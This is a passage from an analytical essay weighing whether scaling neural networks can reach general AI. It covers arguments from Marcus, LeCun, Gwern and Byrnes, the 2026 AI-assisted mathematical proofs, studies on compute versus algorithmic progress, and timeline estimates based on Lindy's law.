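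The file shows that Anthropic found explicit rules useful, but not how much of the agent's ability comes from them. Measuring that would require testing the same rules with a weaker model, and the same model with simpler rules. The ARC-AGI-3 results come close to such a comparison, and in those results both the surrounding software and the model made a large difference.

Marcus's definition also makes his claim easier to satisfy, because he counts a system as partly symbolic whenever it calls ordinary computer code. By that standard, a mathematician with a calculator would be a hybrid too. IF-THEN rules are also already well known. If they were all that large networks lacked, AGI would need no new idea, and the strong hypothesis would be nearly right. But Marcus thinks the networks lack more than rules. He calls neurosymbolic AI just the starting point, with better knowledge, reasoning and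 world models still to come.

Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), combined a neural system with AlexNot, their program that contains no neural network. AlexNot works on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 by an evolutionary search for the small programs that compress the examples best, meaning short programs that leave few errors. Hand-written detectors for basic concepts guide the search. AlexNot alone scored 13.33% on the public puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 each. Together with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 competition, it scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard.

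NVARC had won with 24%, so the symbolic half seems to have helped, although the two scores come from different sets of puzzles. But any two solvers that fail on different puzzles will usually do better together, whatever methods they use. The small network that Faisal describes scored slightly higher by itself. AlexNot is good evidence that symbolic search is useful and takes little compute, but only weak evidence that networks need it.

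### LeCun and the accumulation of errors

LeCun built the convolutional neural network in the late 1980s and spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He left to found AMI Labs, which develops an alternative to language models. In *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), an April lecture, he advised researchers interested in human-level AI not to work on LLMs. He dislikes the term AGI because he considers human intelligence highly specialised, but he has no doubt that machines will eventually surpass people.

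One of his older arguments is that a model which writes one token at a time will drift off course. If each step independently goes wrong with probability $e$, and one mistake ruins the answer, the chance of getting through $n$ steps is

$$P = (1-e)^n$$

Janus used this arithmetic to show why small gains in reliability matter. With $e$ at 1%, the chance of making no errors falls from 37% over 100 steps to about 4 in 100,000 over 1,000 steps. LeCun concluded from this that long answers are hopeless.

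The conclusion fails if the model can notice a mistake and go back. If it still errs on 1% of steps but catches nine in ten of those mistakes and redoes the steps, it completes 1,000 steps correctly 36% of the time. If it catches 99 in 100, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

The most extreme example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in November 2026. The hypothesis concerns prime numbers and had been open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. If a model made errors on 1% of lines and they went uncorrected, a correct proof of that length would be impossible in practice. Lean's checker catches errors that would otherwise invalidate the proof,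 so they can be repaired. Most work has no such checker, so LeCun's argument still has some force wherever models have to judge their own mistakes. In those cases, though, it is an argument about how well models judge their mistakes, not about writing one token at a time.

### Text and the senses

LeCun's other argument is that a four-year-old has already seen slightly more data than a large language model has read, and that all of the child's data is about the physical world. He estimates that a model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, or 0.9 × 10^14 bytes, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry 2 million bytes a second, which comes to 1.1 × 10^14 bytes.

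But the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. One moment of vision is nearly the same as the next, and LeCun wants his own systems to discard most of the detail. People born blind receive no visual data and still learn to reason about the world. And if the only problem were that text is the wrong data, the obvious solution would be to train a large network on video, which is consistent with the strong hypothesis.

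LeCun therefore also needs to show that the usual method fails on video. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token, but nobody can list every possible next frame. If a ball may roll left or right, a network trained to minimise its average error for each pixel does best by drawing a faint ball in both places, which blurs the picture. Newer video generators produce sharp pictures by inventing plausible details. LeCun regards this as covering up the problem, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026).

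### Planning with a world model

What LeCun wants is a system that, as he told Brown University (2026), can "predict the next state of the world that will result from this action". His design for it is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns what the camera sees into a list of numbers, $s_0$, that keeps the important features of the scene and drops the rest. A predictor takes this list and a possible action $a_0$, and works out the list that should describe the next moment. Repeating the step gives an imagined future for a whole sequence of actions:

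$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t)$$

To plan, the system searches for the actions that bring the final $s$ closest to the encoding of the goal, with penalties for anything unsafe along the way. During training, the predictor learns by comparing its predictions with the encoding of what happened next. If the encoder gave every scene the same numbers, the predictions would be perfectly accurate but useless, so JEPA training includes a way to keep the encodings informative.

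V-JEPA 2, which Assran and colleagues at Meta published in 2025, is the main test on robots. They trained an encoder on a million hours of video and a million images, then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. Without further training, the system controlled arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data. It picked up a cup and placed it correctly in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. For these tasks, people supplied pictures of the intermediate stages as well as the goal. In LeCun's full design, a higher level of the system would set those subgoals itself, much as someone travelling from New York to Paris first plans to reach the airport and later works out where to find a taxi.

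The result is impressive for so little robot data, but it is an odd argument against scaling, because V-JEPA 2 is a large network that got most of its knowledge from pretraining on a huge amount of unlabelled video. If JEPA keeps improving with size, it will be another scalable architecture in Gwern's sense, and LeCun will have shown that language models were the wrong thing to scale. A newer study by LeCun and Randall Balestriero bears more directly on size. According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, the study reports that a small model with good data represented the world better than an LLM 660 times larger. That would show that the right data can matter more than size for representing the world, though a model that does this well may still be unable to act in it.

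AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion. LeCun said in July that its V-JEPA models can flag physically impossible events in a video, and he expects to sell the technology for uses such as running power plants and making medicines. He said language models are "completely useless, essentially" for this kind of sensor data. He often points out that a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table without practice and a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours, yet nobody can buy a domestic robot or a level-5 car, which could drive itself anywhere a person can. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but only within limits their operators set.

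This is his strongest evidence, because language models have improved greatly without closing that gap. But it doesn't show why the gap exists. Robots may need a new algorithm or just far more data of the right kind, and moving one cup is too easy a task to tell which.

### Invention and the proofs of 2026

In the April lecture LeCun asked why AI systems can't solve new problems "zero shot", the first time they see them, by searching for a solution. He wrote that agents built on language models have "no reasoning, no way to imagine the effect of actions". On the same slides he acknowledged that AI can prove theorems and win the International Mathematical Olympiad. So he holds that today's systems generally cannot work out solutions to new problems, but treats mathematics as something of an exception.

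It has become a very large exception. OpenAI's models resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May 2026 and the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September. In October the company released hundreds of results at once. Williams counts 706, while *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a count of 377, most of them from a single prompt. The Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20, though the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Nobody could have given the models worked solutions to these problems, because there were none.

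In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called that proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but compared it to Deep Blue's victory at chess, a special-purpose success that led to little else. He pointed out that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, had guided Claude for months. They also relied on Lean and its human-written library, mathlib, which contains over two million lines of mathematics. In 2024, Marcus predicted that methods that depend on checking answers would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far he looks right.

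The comparison with Deep Blue is less convincing, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a language model that people use for many kinds of work. The point about human guidance applies to the Riemann hypothesis but not to the October results that came from a single prompt. Lean does support Marcus's case for hybrids, but a checker only rejects bad steps, and the good ones here came from Alpöge and a neural network.

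The proofs do not rule out a narrower objection. In *LLMs can't jump*, the Google DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy argues that models are good at finding patterns in data and deducing consequences from axioms, but cannot invent new axioms to explain something surprising. His example, as 冷眸 (2026) summarises it in *把爱因斯坦的知识喂给大模型，它能发明相对论吗？*, is Einstein's development of general relativity. Newton's theory had only tiny errors at the time, so a system that learns by reducing error would have had little to work on. Einstein reached his theory by imagining how it would feel to stand in a falling lift. Zahavy's remedy, which resembles LeCun's, is to give the model a simulated physical world in which it can try things out.

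On this view, even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not a counterexample, because a proof from known axioms is deduction. But mathematicians prized the problem partly because they expected its solution to need new mathematics or a connection that nobody had seen. It is still unclear whether Alpöge's proof contains either. The proof is about 60,000 pages long in ordinary notation, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), and mathematicians have only begun to read it.

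## Whether progress came from scale or new ideas, and what that means for timing

GPT-3 learned only by predicting text. The models of late 2026 still start with this pretraining, but developers now use far more compute and data and have added other methods. They train models on human feedback, in which people compare answers and training moves the model towards the kind they prefer. They also use reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, in which a model attempts a maths problem or a program many times, a computer checks each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Models now work through problems before answering, which is called test-time reasoning, and the software around them lets them run code, act on a computer and keep notes.

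Believers in the strong hypothesis and their critics can look at the same list and both feel vindicated:

| Change since GPT-3 | How an advocate of the strong view would classify it | How a critic would classify it |
|---|---|---|
| More compute and data | Scale | Scale, helped by people choosing better data |
| Human feedback | A light adjustment that brings out what pretraining taught | Guidance from people that pretraining could not replace |
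| Test-time reasoning | More compute, spent on answering instead of training | A new method, which larger models did not make unnecessary |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | An old algorithm with more compute behind it | Practice at skills that people selected |
| Software for acting and keeping notes | Ordinary engineering | The symbolic half of a hybrid system |

In a December 2024 comment reprinted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2024), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark granted that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had. But he thought scaling was continuing, because he also counted the compute that models use for test-time reasoning, after training.

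The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the critic's side on reinforcement learning. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He argues that this kind of training would have no future if the laboratories were close to a system that learns like a person. The existence of these companies is good evidence that the laboratories did not have such a system in 2025, but it doesn't rule out that more practice could produce one. Gwern's point about memorising sums applies here too, because with enough different tasks, a general way of learning might become simpler than a separate skill for each.

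Critics can't fairly call reinforcement learning a late addition to the scaling view, because in 2020 Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* already described OpenAI's bet as running simple reinforcement learning algorithms, such as PPO from 2017, on top of large, simple networks. Test-time reasoning is harder to classify. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. That estimate can't hold for every task, because models without test-time reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in 2026, after pretraining compute had grown far more than tenfold. So the strong hypothesis looks false if it means that pretraining alone is enough at any affordable size, but it is still open if it means that known learning methods are enough once they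 get enough compute.

### How Gwern's forecasts fared

Gwern's own forecast was of the broader kind. In 2020 he asked whether people would soon be casually discussing a transformer 100 times the size of GPT-3, trained on 100 times the data, including video and robotics. The transformer would form the core of an agent that learned and planned through reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks, such as coding. He modeled the agent on MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to predict how a game will go and uses those predictions to search ahead. In October 2025 he answered "Roughly, yes" in a note added to the passage.

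The note seems fair. LeCun's estimate of 30 trillion training tokens is exactly 100 times what GPT-3 had, and coding agents are now widely used. But language models mostly plan by writing out their reasoning, which is simpler than MuZero's search. Gwern was also wrong about how people would react, having written in the same essay that it was unlikely many organisations would change their research philosophy, let alone start an arms race.

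In 2022 Gwern made more forecasts in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, and he later added verdicts in brackets. Someone else evaluated the forecasts in October 2024, but the verdicts given here are his own. He had expected large gains from "inner monologue", an early name for having a model reason in text, and wrote in 2025 that the gains still had not ended. He had also expected Google and its rivals to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. ChatGPT came out later that year, and he calls this his most important wrong prediction. He had predicted that the largest vision models would stop being fooled by adversarial examples, which are images subtly altered to cause mistakes. By 2025 nobody had shown this, and researchers had largely dropped the question. His guess that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden improvement has held up very well.

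So a believer in scale could name most of the ingredients in advance, which suggests that the field already had or nearly had them when GPT-3 appeared. This somewhat supports the strong hypothesis in its broader form, but we can learn little from it about how much each ingredient contributed.

### Dividing the credit

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to separate compute from algorithms statistically. They gathered over 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law that gives newer models a bonus. Instead of the actual parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$, it uses "effective" amounts that grow with the year of publication $Y$:

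$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{a(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{b(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here $Y_0$ is a reference year, and $a$ and $b$ are the rates at which algorithms improved. Any improvement that size and data can't explain goes into $a$ and $b$.

On this fit, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, though the 90% interval runs from 2 to 22 months. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved performance by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. Since these figures are multipliers, we can compare their logarithms, which attributes slightly under two thirds of the improvement to compute. A second method averages each factor's contribution over the different orders in which the factors could be added. It attributes 60–95% of the improvement to compute and 5–40% to algorithms. Algorithms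 account for only about 7% of the improvement between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3.

The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, and no pair of models in the data shows a gain that large. Better algorithms and bigger budgets also arrived together, so the statistics can't cleanly separate their effects.

Gundlach and colleagues used experiments instead. They took a small modern transformer and removed its improvements, such as newer activation functions and optimisers, to see how much extra compute it then needed. Most were worth less than a factor of two. Altogether, the modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at this scale. But when the researchers trained both designs at a range of sizes, the gap widened as compute grew. Extrapolated to the budgets of 2023, the total gain was 3,360:

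| Source of the gain | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352 times |
| Growing size and data equally, as Hoffmann and colleagues advised | 3.7 times |
| Everything else in the study | 2.6 times |

These figures suggest that recurrent networks like the LSTM, which Gwern expected to work too, would have fallen further and further behind. In 2023 an LSTM would have matched a transformer trained with 1/352 of the compute. Compute for notable models grew about 4.1 times a year, so 1/352 is roughly what they used four years earlier. The transformer mattered a great deal, but it was already three years old when GPT-3 came out. The only other large gain came from a rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and data. If the extrapolation holds, much of the "algorithmic progress" in pretraining after 2020 came from running a 2017 idea with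 more compute, as the strong hypothesis would predict.

The extrapolation is long, however, because the largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about 1/6,000 as many as GPT-3. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as conclusively shown that algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large scales. Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, is more cautious. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he finds the evidence suggestive but calls the extrapolation heroic. He also accepts that his earlier study may have overstated the yearly rate of progress by a factor of up to nine. His best guess, which now includes training after pretraining, is that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times.

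Ho doubts that architecture can explain a tenfold gain in efficiency each year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier, but the two designs aren't that different. He thinks better data explains much of the difference, and so does Beren in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*.

Patel and a co-author tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026). They trained small models using different combinations of model recipes and public data sets from 2019 to 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data improved results as much as using 12 times more compute, and newer recipes as much as using 3.7 times more. The 2019 data set consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 researchers were filtering scrapes of the whole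 web with classifiers trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

The paper warns against concluding that work on models was unimportant, since much of it kept very large training runs from breaking down. Large models may also gain less from careful filtering, because they have room to learn from mediocre text. Gains from better data don't clearly support either side of the scaling debate, because the strong hypothesis calls for more data, but someone also had to discover which data helps. Critics can add that choosing training text similar to the test raises scores without making the model learn any better.

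These experiments all deal with pretraining, but Patel and his co-author write that many of the gains of the last two years came from reinforcement learning. Nobody has published a comparable breakdown of those gains. Ho notes that there is too little public data on compute used after pretraining even to estimate a trend.

### What researchers expect

In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The wording covers all current approaches, not just language models. Of the 475 participants, 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research, and about 20% were students. Participants could choose which topics to answer, and about 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76%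 may be based on far fewer than 475 answers. Of those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, so they would also side with Marcus.

The report came out in March 2025, before AI systems beat the later ARC tests or proved famous conjectures, so its respondents might answer differently now. They might also disagree about whether a language model trained with reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks is a current approach scaled up or a new one.

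Ilya Sutskever's doubts carry more weight because he used to be one of the main believers in scale. He co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he now divides the field's history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025 and another age of research from 2026, give or take a few years. He has a stake in this being true, since his new company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion and is much smaller than the laboratories it competes with. But an age of research could be short, and neither his remark nor the survey result shows how long the missing ideas would take to find.

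### How long a new paradigm would take

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander supposes for the sake of argument that language models can never become AGI, and estimates when their replacement should arrive. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again.

The rule follows from assuming that today is a random moment in the gap between two breakthroughs. The share of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If $t$ years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of waiting more than $x$ further years is

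$$P = \frac{t}{t+x}$$

The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the rule gives an even chance of something equally important within the next nine years and a one-in-four chance within three. Alexander points out that people who expect language models to become AGI think it will take about three years. The rule also gives a one-in-four chance of waiting more than 27 years and a one-in-ten chance of waiting more than 81. Alexander says the rule has a heavy tail but doesn't mention these longer waits.

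Much depends on which breakthrough starts the clock. Here is the formula applied to four from his list of landmarks:

| Last comparable breakthrough | One-in-four chance within | Even chance within | One-in-four chance of more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time reasoning (2024) | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformers (2017) | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
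| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

If test-time reasoning was a new idea, as some critics hold, the field found it within about four years of GPT-3. Needing another idea like it is therefore a weak reason to expect a long wait for AGI. Critics who predict a long wait have to argue that AGI needs a bigger advance, at least as big as deep learning itself.

Past gaps are a poor guide to future ones. On Alexander's list, a gap of 43 years, from 1967 to 2010, is followed by gaps of 7, 5 and 2 years. He thinks his estimates are, if anything, too slow, because there are far more researchers now and AI will increasingly help them. Sutskever, quoted by Gwern, once gave another reason for the long gap. He said the ideas already existed, but the field lacked data, compute and the conviction that they would work. If so, the gap depended more on the growth of compute than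 on the passage of time. That supports Alexander's conclusion, since compute is now plentiful, but it also removes the basis for his estimates.

Alexander expects a new paradigm to spread quickly once someone finds it. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he says developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the data centres now exist. He even thinks that if language models stalled, laboratories would try the proposals they already have and find one that works after "a few months of confusion". He names no case where that happened. The work of Gundlach and colleagues suggests the search could take longer, because a method whose advantage grows with scale may look mediocre in a small trial. A laboratory might therefore have to spend heavily on several candidates before it could tell which one works best at scale.

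### If several ideas are missing

Alexander's calculation is for one breakthrough, but the AAAI panel named several gaps. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists them as long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular events, causal reasoning and dealing with the physical world. Critics often add data efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from each example.

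If three of these each need a separate discovery as large as the transformer, applying Alexander's rule to each independently gives a one in eight chance of having all three within nine years, and an even chance within about 35. That is a reasonable case for expecting general AI to take decades. Its weak point is the assumption that the problems are separate, because pretraining improved translation, summarising and question answering all at once, though researchers had worked on them separately for years. Some of the panel's gaps have also narrowed without an obvious new paradigm. GPT-6 Astra kept useful notes on the games it played, and Claude worked with a mathematician for months on the Riemann hypothesis.

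It is much less clear that data efficiency has improved. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that models have become much better at learning from each example, and thinks developers have mainly given them broader and better data. His later experiment fits this view. If models still need vast numbers of examples for every job, collecting those examples could take years or decades. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow very rapid progress but probably not stop it.

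Continual learning means that a system keeps learning from its experience and retains what it learns. Developers freeze a model's parameters before releasing it. The model can still use what it reads in a conversation or saves in its notes, but doing so doesn't change the network. In 2022 Gwern predicted that large models would naturally learn continually if people kept training them. In 2025 he wrote that research still strongly supported this prediction, but that nobody used continual learning in practice.

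Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI that learns like a brain might work, disagrees. Readers discussing Alexander's post at Astral Codex Ten quote his belief that nobody can turn the training of language models into "a 'real' continual learning algorithm". As they explain his argument, a system built by imitating people's text can't become a real continual learner through later training, and has to have the right kind of learning from the start. One reader replied that models already learn by reinforcement as well as imitation, and that the obstacle may be commercial, because each customer would need a separate copy of the model and would lose what that copy had learned whenever a new version came out. Another said that continual learning is of little use without data efficiency, since nobody wants an assistant that needs 500 demonstrations of a task that a person learns from five.

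Byrnes largely agrees with LeCun and Marcus about what language models lack, but unlike them, he thinks the paradigm that replaces language models could arrive abruptly. An algorithm that learned continually and from few examples could run on the data centres that companies have built for language models, so it might quickly go from an obscure result to a very capable system. In that case, people watching slow progress on the known gaps would have almost no warning that such a system was coming.
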